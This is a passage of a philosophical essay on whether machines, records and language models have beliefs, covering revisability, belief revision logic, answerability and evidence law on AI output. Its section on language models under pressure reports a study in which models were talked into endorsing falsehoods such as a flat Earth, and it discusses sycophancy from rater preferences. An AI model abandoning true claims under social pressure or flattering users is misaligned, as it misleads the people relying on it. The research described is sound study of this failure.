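Because people are unlikely to agree soon on whether any machine is conscious, Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief\*" for everything belief involves except conscious experience. A language model believes\* a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked, often relies on it when answering other questions, draws obvious conclusions from it, and rarely denies it or anything that obviously follows from it. These tendencies should also last until new evidence appears.

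In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that models met these conditions for some common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, its answer began with iron and ended with cobalt, which is correct. ChatGPT 4.5 kept changing its answer on whether waffles are better than eggs. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study were more than a year newer and gave much more consistent answers, at least to the kinds of question in that study.

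Schwitzgebel expects people to stop adding an asterisk to "belief" when they talk about machines. He imagines a robot that helps nurses and has learned that a patient's pills are in the second drawer on the left. If somebody moves the pills while the robot is away, it will go to the old drawer, tell anyone who asks that the pills are there, and start a search when it finds the drawer empty. The easiest explanation is that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer. The ward's inventory may contain the same mistake, but nobody needs to say that the inventory thinks the pills are there, because it won't do anything in response to the empty drawer.

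## Changing a view in response to evidence

When the robot on the ward finds the second drawer empty, it stops treating that drawer as the place where the pills are. The inventory still lists them there until somebody edits it, and the edit may have nothing to do with what is in the drawer. A clerk might correct the entry after looking inside, or change it by typing on the wrong line.

People can change their minds because of something they have found out, though they also lose beliefs for reasons unconnected with evidence, such as a blow to the head. Many philosophers think that a state its holder could never change in response to evidence is not a belief. That would help explain why the inventory has no beliefs. It might also mean that some people do not believe the things they are surest of, if no evidence could change their minds about them.

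### Helton's argument

One way to connect belief with evidence is to say that people tend to give up beliefs when the evidence goes against them. Psychologists have found a good deal that counts against this, since people often avoid opposing arguments and keep their views after hearing them. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, defends a weaker connection, on which believers must be able to revise their beliefs but need not be inclined to. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

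1. If someone believes something and has strong enough evidence against it, which nothing else they know defeats, then rationality requires them to revise the belief.
2. If rationality requires someone to revise a mental state, then they can revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.
3. So if someone believes something and has evidence of this kind against it, they can revise the belief with the mechanisms and skills they already have.

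If a person can't revise a state in this way, Helton concludes, it must be something else, such as an assumption or a pretence.

The first premise fits ordinary cases. Parents who believe their child did not shoplift, and then watch security footage of the child doing it, ought to reconsider. Other duties may outweigh this one, and perhaps a good parent should go on believing the child, but the footage is still evidence against the belief. The premise also distinguishes belief from some other attitudes, such as imagining. Someone who imagines ruling Sweden during a dull lecture has excellent evidence that they don't, but is not irrational to keep imagining it.

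The second premise is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Someone who reads no Mandarin is not irrational for keeping a belief after looking at a Mandarin text that refutes it. One could object that this person lacks the evidence. Helton replies with the case of someone partway through a long mathematical proof, who has all the evidence needed for the next conclusion but is already thinking as hard as they can. This person is not irrational for failing to reach it.

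The phrase about mechanisms and skills is meant to handle cases like that of a juror who dislikes the defendant so much that they dwell on the incriminating evidence and ignore the rest. While the dislike lasts, the juror can't believe the defendant is innocent, though they surely ought to. Helton answers that the dislike is a passing mental state, not a missing ability. The juror has the mechanisms and skills to revise the belief, and would do so if the dislike went away.

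Not every change counts as a revision. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier version of the paper, gives three conditions:

- The change must be a response to evidence. If lightning strikes someone and they no longer believe that today is Wednesday, they have not revised the belief rationally.
- It must go in the right direction. Good evidence against a belief should weaken or remove it, or lead its holder to suspend judgement.
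- The evidence must not work by accident. Suppose someone who doubts that aliens exist reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has caught one, falls off their chair in shock, and loses the doubt because of the bang on the head. The evidence caused the change, but by the wrong route.

A medical chart has no mechanisms of its own for responding to evidence. If a nurse reads a negative allergy test and changes the chart's "Y" to an "N", the chart can seem to meet all three conditions, because the change is a response to evidence, in the right direction and not accidental. But the nurse made that response, and Helton asks whether a state can change through the mechanisms of whoever has it.

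A hospital could connect the laboratory's computer to the chart so that a negative result removed the "Y" automatically. The chart would then meet the three conditions for one kind of evidence. But the "Y" would remain if a nurse typed into the notes that the patient took amoxicillin last month and was fine, and Helton's requirement covers any sufficiently strong evidence the believer has. Helton also presents revisability only as necessary for belief, so adding more such connections would not be enough to make the chart a believer.

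### Stubborn opinions, fixed ideas and faith

Most stubborn opinions pass Helton's test. In a 2012 experiment by Christina Schwind and colleagues, people said whether they approved of healthy people taking medicines to improve their abilities, and then chose one of eight short arguments to read. They tended to pick an argument for their own side, and their views hardly moved. When the researchers encouraged people to read an argument for the other side, people moderated their views, which shows that their opinions could be revised.

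The theory is harder to accept in Helton's example of Sheryl, who believes, on good evidence, that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain injury then leaves her unable to change this one view. She sees flyers about the market's move to Sundays, hears about it from friends, and even comes across the market on a Sunday. But she still tells people it is on Fridays and turns up every Friday with her shopping bags. Helton says Sheryl does not believe that the market is on Fridays.

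Most people would say that she does. She sincerely asserts it, acts on it and reasons from it, which is nearly everything the functional account of belief requires. Helton replies that each of these can occur without belief. Children act on their pretences, and a geometry student can reason from the supposition that a triangle has four sides. Helton's example with all three features comes from the novel *Uncle Vampire*, in which a teenager copes with abuse by fantasising that her uncle is a vampire. The example offers only modest support, because a reader could equally conclude that the girl half believes the fantasy.

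The philosopher Michael Bishop, commenting on the earlier paper, asked about a person with the same injury who never sees a flyer. Helton answered that this person's view is not a belief either, because it would not change if the evidence arrived. Sheryl therefore stopped believing when she was injured, although nothing she said or did would have been different until the first flyer appeared. When questioned further, Helton also accepted that being a belief is not what makes a view guide action, since an unrevisable view would guide action in the same way. This is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the main role of beliefs is to explain people's behaviour.

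Religious faith can also be revisable. Some people lose their faith because they come to think that a good God would not allow so much suffering. But Helton considers someone who makes a leap of faith that no evidence could undo. On Helton's view, this person does not believe that God exists, even though they pray, attend services and draw conclusions from God's existence.

Neil Van Leeuwen, another commentator, made this more plausible with an example set in September 1977, a month after Elvis Presley died. Sam has missed the news and plans to look up Elvis's concert dates. Terry has heard the news, rejected it, and set up a shrine. A newspaper would change Sam's mind at once, while more evidence might only make Terry more devoted. These do look like two different attitudes, but it is less clear that only Sam's should be called belief. Van Leeuwen points out that in everyday speech people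 use the word more for religious and ideological attitudes than for matters of fact.

### Delusions and masked capacities

Delusions are a more serious problem, because they are common in psychiatry and doctors ordinarily class them as beliefs. People with Cotard delusion think they are dead. One patient agreed that she could feel her heart beating, and that other dead people would not feel theirs, but said her case was unique. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes delusions as "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". If that is right, either delusions are not beliefs or beliefs need not respond to evidence, and philosophers have defended both conclusions.

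Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, rejects the two sides' shared assumption and argues that people with delusions can respond rationally to evidence against their delusions. Having a capacity does not mean always using it successfully. A runner who can cover 10 kilometres in under 40 minutes will not do it with an injured knee. Similarly, a fragile glass won't break if it is wrapped in thick padding, which philosophers say "masks" its fragility. Flores argues that the capacity to respond to evidence can be masked too, because many people with delusions have strange experiences that seem to confirm the delusion, and some have strong motives for keeping it.

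Flores supports this with the case of LU, a patient who thought she was dead. LU told her examiners that she had known her grandmother was dead because her grandmother's eyes were closed and she was not moving. LU admitted that she herself was moving and talking, which did not fit with being dead, and she became less certain. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. Flores adds that talking therapy that examines the evidence helps many patients.

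Other patients avoid the evidence. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang recalls that during an episode of Cotard delusion, she stayaway from signs that she was alive. She would have had little reason to do this if the evidence could not affect her. People with schizophrenia also adjust their strongly held views when evidence goes against them, though less than others do. Flores attributes this difference partly to a tendency to find far-fetched explanations plausible, which gives them more ways to explain the evidence away.

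This is good evidence that many delusions respond to evidence to some extent. The argument from recovery is weaker. Flores thinks it unlikely that patients lose the capacity to respond to evidence when they become ill and regain it when they recover, but people often lose abilities during an illness and regain them afterwards. Also, if every failure to respond can be put down to a mask, no amount of stubbornness could show that someone lacks the capacity. The claim that a capacity is masked is testable only where someone can say in advance what would remove the mask, as therapists do when they predict that a certain treatment will help.

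### Objections to arguing from "ought" to "can"

Sharon Ryan objects to the principle that "ought" implies "can" with a case like that of the juror. You are so fond of a friend that you can't believe she stole from you, despite conclusive evidence. Ryan thinks you ought to change your mind anyway. Helton answers, as before, that fondness is a mental state and not a missing ability. If you would still believe she was innocent after the friendship ended, Helton no longer finds it obvious that you ought to revise that belief.

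Others argue that people cannot choose their beliefs, and so cannot have duties about them. Helton replies that people can't choose their emotions at will either, yet someone who has needlessly hurt a friend ought to feel remorse, and the friend could reasonably resent it if they only pretended to. This seems right, and it means that being able to do something doesn't require being able to do it at will. People can recognise a voice or fall asleep, for example, without deciding to.

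Van Leeuwen's objection is more damaging. Suppose the owners of a dog named Ireland insist that she ought to come when called. "Ought" implies "can", so she can. Nobody should accept this without checking whether the dog is deaf, because the owners may be wrong about what she ought to do.

Helton agrees that facts about psychology could overturn a supposed duty, and for this reason rejects the plausible idea that people ought to form their beliefs on good evidence. According to one theory, people automatically believe almost everything they consider, at least at first. If they can't help this, such a duty would imply, by the same style of argument, that they have hardly any beliefs. The duty to revise beliefs remains, because experiments like Schwind's suggest that people can usually do it.

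However, if duties have to fit the facts about believers, someone who thinks Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays can easily reply that people ought to revise their beliefs unless an injury prevents it. On this view, Sheryl has a belief and an excuse for not revising it. Helton's first premise rules this out, because it states that the duty holds necessarily, for every belief. But anyone who gives this reply rejects that premise, and ordinary examples about shoplifting do not settle whether the duty has exceptions.

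Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, also rejects the first premise, because it makes no sense to tell an animal what it ought to believe. Bees seem to keep a mental map of their surroundings and to change it when another bee's dance tells them where to find pollen. Flores counts this as responding to evidence, though nobody could blame a bee for failing to do so. Caterpillars, by contrast, find food by climbing towards the light, and no new information changes this behaviour. If someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, they will climb down and starve.

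Flores reaches a conclusion close to Helton's, without appealing to duty, by asking what people need the concept of belief for. One important use is to pick out the attitudes that we can change by offering evidence, as opposed to bullying or flattery. Saying that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays would wrongly suggest that it is worth showing her a flyer. But we also use the concept to predict what people will do, and anyone who wants to find Sheryl on a Friday morning has good reason to say that she believes it is market day. Flores is open to the milder view that responding to evidence is typical of belief but not strictly necessary for it. Since the two uses of the concept conflict in Sheryl's case, the milder view seems safer.

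### Which belief to give up

A reasonable person who learns that they were wrong may still not know which of their beliefs is false. Logicians have studied this problem mostly using AGM, a theory named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences and describes three kinds of change. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever is needed to keep the set consistent.

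In the standard theory, *K* contains everything that follows logically from what is in it. No real person believes all of that, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested that *K* holds what someone is committed to believing. A more realistic alternative is a belief base, a finite list of the sentences that someone explicitly holds. Suppose a doctor's base contains two sentences:

- *p*: this patient is allergic to penicillin.
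- If *p* then *q*: if the patient is allergic, the skin test will be positive.

Together they imply *q*, that the test will be positive. The test then comes back negative, so the doctor learns not-*q*. Simply adding this would produce a contradiction. The doctor must first contract the base so that it no longer implies *q*, and then add not-*q*. In symbols, where ∗ stands for revision, ÷ for contraction and ¬ for "not",

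*K* ∗ ¬*q* = (*K* ÷ *q*) + ¬*q*.

To contract without losing more than necessary, the theory starts with the largest parts of the base that do not imply *q*. There are two, {*p*} and {if *p* then *q*}, because neither sentence implies *q* without the other. A selection function then selects one or both, and the doctor keeps the sentences common to every selected part. If it selects both, nothing is left, because they have no sentence in common.

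| What the doctor gives up | What the doctor holds after adding not-*q* | What follows about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The rule about the test | *p*, not-*q* | Allergic, and the test missed it |
| The allergy | If *p* then *q*, not-*q* | Not allergic |
| Both | Not-*q* | Nothing about the allergy |

All three results are consistent, and there is no logical reason to prefer one. A doctor who knows that the skin test sometimes misses allergies will give up the rule, while one who trusts the test and remembers how many penicillin allergy labels are wrong will give up the belief that the patient is allergic. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, or how useful they are for inquiry and decisions, and giving up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature would usually outrank single observations. But the theory specifies only the form of the ranking, so the ranking itself must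 come from elsewhere. Doyle's reason maintenance program avoids the choice in simple cases because the staff have already recorded which findings defeat which conclusions.

It also matters which sentences are on the list. Another doctor might have read in one note that the patient was allergic and in another that the test would be positive. This doctor's base is {*p*, *q*}, which has the same logical consequences as the first doctor's, so we could not tell the two doctors apart by those consequences alone. But when the test comes back negative, the second doctor can give up *q* and keep *p*, because nothing in the base connects them.

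The standard theory of belief change has some odd results because it counts every logical consequence of a person's beliefs as a belief. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. The theory implies that this person should go back to believing in both the son and the daughter. It removes as little as possible, so it keeps the sentence "if she had a child, she had a son and a daughter", which followed from the original beliefs. A belief base can avoid this because it lists only beliefs that were explicitly entered, and nobody entered that sentence.

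### Corrections and changes in the world

Changing a "Y" to an "N" can mean that the patient was never allergic, or that they were allergic as a child and grew out of it, as usually happens with the most common kind of penicillin allergy. If the patient was never allergic, the old entry was a mistake, and the childhood rash needs another explanation. If they outgrew the allergy, the entry was true for years, and the doctors who acted on it were right to do so.

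The computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon named this distinction in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* (1991). Revision incorporates new information about an unchanged world, while update brings a database in line with changes in the world. An instruction to raise Joe's salary by 5% is an update, because it does not imply that anyone was wrong about the old salary. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that the AGM rules need drastic changes to describe updates.

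What you should conclude from a new piece of information depends on whether it reports a discovery or a change. Suppose you know that exactly one of two lamps is on, but not which. If someone looks and tells you that the left lamp is on, you should conclude that the right one is off. AGM gives this result because it adds any news that is consistent with what you already believe. Now suppose someone instead goes into the room to make sure that the left lamp is on, switching it on if necessary. You learn the same sentence, that the left lamp is on, but the right one may now be on too.

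A program can follow both sets of rules, and it would then do more than a chart. It would find the entries that conflict with a new one, remove as few as it could, and distinguish a correction from a change in the world if someone specified which was which. But the basic AGM rules require it to accept every new sentence it receives, so a prankster's entry would have the same effect as a laboratory's. Following the rules may not be enough to count as revising beliefs, because the program works out what follows from accepting the evidence without judging whether the evidence is good.

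Logicians have designed versions that can reject an input, usually because it conflicts with something ranked as more important, but a programmer has to supply the ranking. That alone does not disqualify the program, since people also get much of their sense of what to trust from others. A bigger difference is that people revise their rankings as well as their beliefs. For example, a doctor who sees several negative tests turn out to be wrong will start to trust the test less. A program that learned its own ranking from experience, on any subject, would be much closer to Helton's requirement. Language models are the obvious systems to examine next because nobody writes their rankings by hand.

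### Language models under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models hold on to well-established claims when a user challenges them without offering evidence. They used five false statements: the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each model and statement, they ran five conversations of up to 20 turns.

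All the models initially rejected the false statement. The user then pressed them in four general ways: appealing to friendship and trust, raising sceptical doubts about whether a system trained on text can know anything, exploiting small concessions they had already made, and criticising how they argued. A model counted as yielding if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one, but not if it only became less confident.

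Every model eventually yielded. The older ones typically yielded to social pressure alone, within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted social pressure by pointing out the manipulation or refusing to continue, but later gave way to sceptical arguments or to criticism of how they were arguing. They first admitted that their confidence was only a product of their training, then applied this to the particular claim, and finally withdrew it.

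A model that has said both that the Earth is round and that it cannot verify anything for itself faces a choice like the doctor's about what to give up. It can avoid the conflict by taking back the second statement or by denying that it has any bearing on the first. Giving up the claim that the Earth is round is the worst option, because so much else depends on it. When the models yielded, they gave up that claim, even though it should have been the most entrenched.

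The result is weaker than it may sound, because a model counted as having yielded if it did so in just one of five conversations. Sokol and colleagues do not report how often each outcome occurred, or how often models endorsed a falsehood rather than suspending judgement. They also write in one place that a conversation ended when the model yielded, and in another that it continued for all 20 turns. The study includes no comparison with less important claims, so it can't show that models protect arithmetic no better than trivia.

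The researchers also did not test any humans. They expect that people would more often say something like "I can't answer your argument, but the Earth is round anyway", and they note that no model said this at the point where it yielded. That is true almost by definition, since a model that kept its claim would not have yielded. People can also withdraw a claim while still believing it. A philosophy student may agree in a seminar that nobody can be certain of having hands, but still act as though she has them.

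Something similar may have happened with the models. After accepting that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described a sun circling overhead like a lamp. This could reflect a new belief or elaborate pretense. The prompts discouraged pretending, and the researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model can pretend without saying so. As with the models trained to speak as historical figures, probing the activations could help separate the two explanations, and Sokol and colleagues suggest doing this at the moment a model yields.

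Helton's claim that a belief must be open to revision is compatible with Sokol and colleagues' claim that a core belief should resist revision, as long as the challenge contains no evidence. Being friends with someone is not evidence about the capital of Spain, and a general doubt about knowledge counts no more against the Moon landings than against anything else. But a model trained to defend the shape of the Earth against every challenge, including good evidence, would get a perfect score on the test and have something more like Sheryl's fixed idea.

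### Whether models respond to good evidence

A model that changes its view when flattered may still pass Helton's test, because it may also be able to change its view in response to evidence. Similarly, a person whose belief about the day of the week changed because lightning struck them could also have changed it by looking at a calendar. To find out whether models can revise their views rationally, researchers have to give them real evidence and check whether they respond correctly.

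The results so far are mixed. Sokol and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bryan Wilie and others, in which even large models did little better than chance at deciding whether new information should change an earlier conclusion. The models wrongly gave up some conclusions and wrongly kept others. Those models are now old, but newer ones still make errors. In the 2026 *OptimismBench* tests, Claude models sometimes moved their estimates the wrong way, and so failed Helton's second condition. More encouragingly, Chen and colleagues found models using rules of thumb to weigh evidence, and these often worked better than exact calculation.

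These failures, which people often make too, do not show that the models lack the capacity to respond well. Something may mask that capacity, and one likely cause is the training that makes models agreeable. Researchers who documented this tendency in 2023 suggested that it arose because the people who rated models' answers preferred to be agreed with. In 2025, other researchers built tests to measure how far it goes over a long conversation. The improvement between October 2025 and February 2026 suggests that developers can reduce this tendency.

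Whether a belief has been revised also depends on whether the believer is the model or a single instance of it, running in one conversation. Suppose a drug is withdrawn after a model's training ends, and a user pastes in the official notice. The instance in that conversation can read the notice and stop recommending the drug, but other instances will go on recommending it, including the next one this user starts. If the believer is the instance, it has revised a belief on good evidence, but if the believer is the model, its belief will stay the same until the developers retrain it or give it access to the notice.

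Retraining is hard to classify. Developers who adjust a model's weights to remove an error are in some ways like the nurse who corrects the chart, since they judged the evidence. But the adjustment also uses the network's own way of learning. Flores would probably not count retraining as responding to evidence if it worked only by repetition, because she requires that a single piece of evidence be able to change a belief, and the weights normally shift a little at a time over many examples. An instance reading a notice does much better by this standard.

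A view can therefore go wrong by resisting evidence or by changing in response to things that are not evidence. Sheryl's view never changes, even at the sight of the market on a Sunday, and models often defended implanted facts almost as stubbornly. A model makes the opposite mistake when, for the sake of a friendship, it agrees that evolution is false.

Counting how often a system changes its answer cannot detect both a failure to respond to good evidence and a tendency to give in to pressure. Sheryl would get full marks on a test that only applied pressure, and a model that agreed with everyone would get full marks on one that only presented good evidence. A fair test would challenge the same view with evidence and with pressure, then compare the responses. A doctor who believes that a patient is allergic to penicillin should reconsider after a negative test from a reliable laboratory,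 but not because a visitor keeps insisting that the patient will be fine. A system that changed its answer equally readily in both cases would not be responding to the laboratory's result, even if its new answer was right.

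## Being questioned and answering for what one holds

A colleague who disagrees with the doctor about the patient's allergy can ask for the doctor's reasons and raise objections. If an entry in the chart looks wrong, staff question whoever wrote it rather than the chart. Some philosophers think this is the difference that matters, because part of holding a view is having to answer for it.

### Plato's complaints about writing

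In Plato's *Phaedrus*, in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation, Socrates compares written words to painted figures, which look alive but stay silent if anyone asks them a question. He makes three complaints:

- Written words repeat themselves. A reader who questions them only gets the same words again.
- They cannot choose their readers. They reach people who understand them and people who have no interest in them, and cannot tell when to keep quiet.
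- They cannot defend themselves. When someone attacks them unfairly, they need their "father", the author, to help.

A record can avoid some of these complaints but not others. A hospital database gives different answers to different queries, and its passwords keep some readers out. But it cannot defend an allergy entry that a doctor disputes. Even Doyle's program, which can list the reasons for an entry, cannot answer an objection that the staff did not foresee.

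People can also fall short in all three ways and still have beliefs. A frightened witness may answer every question with the same sentence, a tactless guest may say things to the wrong people, and many of us go on believing things after losing arguments about them. These cases are no problem for Plato. He contrasts writing with speech that can defend itself and knows when to be silent, which Phaedrus takes to be the speech of someone who knows the subject. The passage is about knowledge and teaching, so using it to explain belief requires a further argument.

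### Holding a view as taking on a commitment

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom considers a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person with good eyesight, but Brandom denies that it is claiming anything, because it doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured", or as ruling out "That's green". A person who calls something red has to be able to use at least some of these connections, and so takes part in what Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

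Brandom describes this game as a kind of scorekeeping. Each player keeps track of what the others are committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. A doctor who says that the patient is allergic to penicillin is also committed to what follows from it, for example that amoxicillin would be dangerous, even if the doctor has not thought of that. Listeners may repeat the claim and refer anyone who doubts it back to the doctor. If a colleague produces a negative test, the doctor must defend the claim or withdraw it.

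The doctor does not have to justify everything in advance. Brandom thinks many claims are in good standing until somebody gives a reason to doubt them, much as Harman thought people may keep a belief until something counts against it. This view avoids the endless demand for reasons that arises if every belief needs a stored justification.

Brandom's account of what people do when they claim something is convincing, but it is less convincing about beliefs that nobody announces. A spy who has never told anyone where the documents are still has a belief about where they are, though no other player could have entered it on the score. A defender of Brandom could answer that people learn to make claims aloud before they make them silently, as they learn to do sums on paper before doing them in their heads. That may explain how the spy came to have such thoughts, but the belief itself still doesn't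 seem to depend on the other players.

In *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), Donald Davidson made the stronger claim that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief. His main example is a person who thinks there is a coin in their pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. The person is surprised, and Davidson thought that surprise involves noticing a difference between what one believed and what turned out to be so, which requires the idea that a belief can be false. He argued that people get this idea only by interpreting what others say, and concluded that only creatures with language have beliefs.

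It is doubtful that surprise requires the concept of belief. A person can be startled by an empty pocket because they expected a coin, without thinking about their expectations. Schwitzgebel's imaginary robot would start searching if it found the drawer empty, and it could do this just by comparing the drawer with its stored map. Davidson could reply that such reactions are not surprise in his sense, but then it is less obvious that every believer must be capable of surprise.

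Richard Moran and Pamela Hieronymi approach the subject from the believer's point of view. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran builds on Gareth Evans's observation that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world politics and not about yourself. Moran concludes that a person who answers this way is making up their mind, and so can speak for the belief with an authority that an observer lacks.

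Moran contrasts this with a patient in psychoanalysis who learns from the evidence of her own behaviour that she feels betrayed. She may be sure that the analyst is right, yet find no betrayal when she thinks about what the other person did. She knows about her attitude much as she might from reading her file. He thinks something has gone wrong, because she can report the attitude but cannot endorse it.

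Hieronymi argues in *Controlling Attitudes* (2006) that to believe something is to have settled for oneself whether it is so. Other people can therefore ask for the believer's reasons and criticise the believer if those reasons are poor. This view also explains why money is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. If a drug company offers the doctor £1,000 to believe that the patient has no allergy, the belief may be profitable, but the offer has no bearing on whether the patient is allergic.

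On this view, a person can be answerable for a belief without having chosen it, and without being able to give a good answer. "I'm sure, but I can't remember why" is a disappointing reply to a sensible question. A person who cannot speak after a stroke cannot reply at all, but it still makes sense to wonder what reasons they have. It makes no sense to ask for someone's reasons for having a headache, though we can ask what caused it. If we ask for the reasons behind a chart entry, we mean the reasons of the person who made it.

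### Dogs, small children and opinions

One objection to many of these accounts is that animals and infants have beliefs but cannot answer for them. Norman Malcolm gave the example of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak.

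Davidson replied that it is unclear what the dog is supposed to believe. Perhaps it thinks the cat went up the oak, or up the oldest tree in sight, or up the tree the cat climbed last time. These are different beliefs for a person, but nothing the dog does seems to distinguish them. That is a good reason to be cautious about the exact content of a dog's beliefs, but a weaker reason to deny that the dog has any, since the content of people's beliefs is often vague too.

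Small children are an even harder case for Davidson. In an experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983), children hear a story in which a boy puts some chocolate in one cupboard and his mother moves it to another while he is out playing. When an experimenter asks where the boy will look for it, most three-year-olds choose the cupboard where the chocolate is now. Psychologists have often concluded that children this young do not yet understand false belief. If so, Davidson's theory implies that they have no beliefs, even about the chocolate they have just correctly located. Some later experiments, which measured where infants look, suggested that children grasp false belief much earlier, though other researchers have had trouble repeating several of these results. It would be odd if whether a child has a belief about the chocolate depended on how that dispute turns out.

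Dennett's essay *How to Change Your Mind* (1978) in effect partly supports each side. He drew on Ronald de Sousa, who in 1971 compared assenting to a sentence to betting on its truth. People and animals both have beliefs, which guide their actions and vary in strength. People who have language can also bet on sentences, and Dennett calls the results opinions. The dog believes that the cat is in the oak, but it has no opinion on the subject because it has never assented to a sentence about it.

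Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, cites both works to support a similar division between belief, which comes in degrees, and assent, which is all or nothing. People normally assent only to what they think is more likely true than not. Engel calls assents the tip of an iceberg, since people never consider whether to assent to most of what they believe.

A person can also assent to a sentence without believing what it says. Engel imagines a reader who knows nothing about Chinese philosophy and finds this sentence in a book by a renowned expert: "Zhuangzi's principle is that you cannot get a *shi* without having a *cheng*." The reader may trust the expert and hold the sentence true, but cannot believe what it says without knowing what a *shi* or a *cheng* is. Someone can therefore bet on a sentence without much grasp of its content, which is a reason for caution about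 anything that produces confident sentences.

Dennett's division between beliefs and opinions fits ordinary cases well. Brandom's scorekeeping describes opinions well, and an animal that takes no part in it may still have beliefs. Hieronymi would object, because she means her account to cover ordinary beliefs that nobody has put into words. But even if she is right about adults, the dog and the three-year-old make it hard to claim that every believer must be able to answer for its beliefs. That a record can't answer for what it holds is therefore good evidence that it has no opinions, but much weaker evidence that it has no beliefs.

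### Records and opinions in court

Courts have practical reasons to care whether they can question the source of a claim. Under the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), hearsay is a statement made outside the current hearing and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions. The drafters explained that a witness may have seen, remembered or described things badly. To expose such faults, witnesses should ideally testify under oath, in front of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination, none of which is possible for a letter.

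The same letter may be good evidence of something else. In one case the drafters cite, a car manufacturer had cancelled a dealer's franchise and produced customers' complaint letters to show why. The letters were not hearsay, because the question was why the manufacturer had acted, not whether the complaints were fair. Yeo's Egyptian overseer is similar, because a reader can trust the record of the claim while doubting the claim.

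The rules also distinguish asserting a belief from showing it. In an English case from the 1830s, a judge imagined a sea captain who inspects a ship carefully and then sails in it with his family. The captain evidently believes the ship is safe, but he has not told anyone so. The American drafters held that "nothing is an assertion unless intended to be one", so conduct like this is not hearsay. They admitted that nobody has tested the captain's eyesight or memory, but thought the danger small when a person does not intend to assert anything. A court can therefore learn what someone believes without questioning them.

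A medical chart is usually admitted as evidence under the business records exception to the hearsay rule. Rule 803(6), in the United States Code (2011), covers a record of "an act, event, condition, opinion, or diagnosis". Someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at about the time of what it describes, and the organisation must have made and kept such records as a regular practice. *§ 33.10 Business Records* quotes the drafters' reasons for trusting these records, which include systematic checking and habits of precision that come from routine. The hospital's records manager can testify that the chart meets the rule's requirements without knowing anything about the patient. In effect, the court accepts evidence of how the chart was made and kept in place of a chance to question the nurse. Ohio's more cautious version of the rule leaves out opinions and diagnoses.

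An expert witness may offer an opinion in person. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The other side can then cross-examine the expert.

Artificial intelligence fits badly into this scheme, because a party could give the jury a program's conclusion without calling anyone who understands the program. In August 2025, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold such conclusions to the standards for expert opinion. The proposal exempted simple instruments such as thermometers, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee revised the proposal in May 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee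 on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the new draft, which would ordinarily require a party to have a human expert explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof, such as studies showing a low error rate.

The committee acknowledged that nobody can cross-examine an AI system, and called this a concern even where the output is reliable. Plato's Socrates teases Phaedrus about people in earlier times, who would listen to an oak or a rock "provided only it spoke the truth". Under the exception for low error rates, a court could likewise accept reliable output from a system that nobody can question.

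Rule 707 is not in force. In May, the committee decided not to seek another round of public comment and to consult technical experts first. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

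Lawyers question the people who use these systems. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas case about a fatal factory explosion, in which 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness. The opposing lawyers obtained about 350 pages of his exchanges with ChatGPT, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". Because he had signed his report, he had to answer for it at trial, where the opposing lawyers called him as a witness and told the jury that AI had written 90% of it.

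### Plato's complaints about language models

The complaint about repetition clearly doesn't apply to language models. If a user asks what a sentence means, a model can rephrase it, give an example, or explain a word. If anything, models vary too much. A scroll's text stays the same, but a model may answer the same question differently in two conversations, which makes it harder to say what the model's view is.

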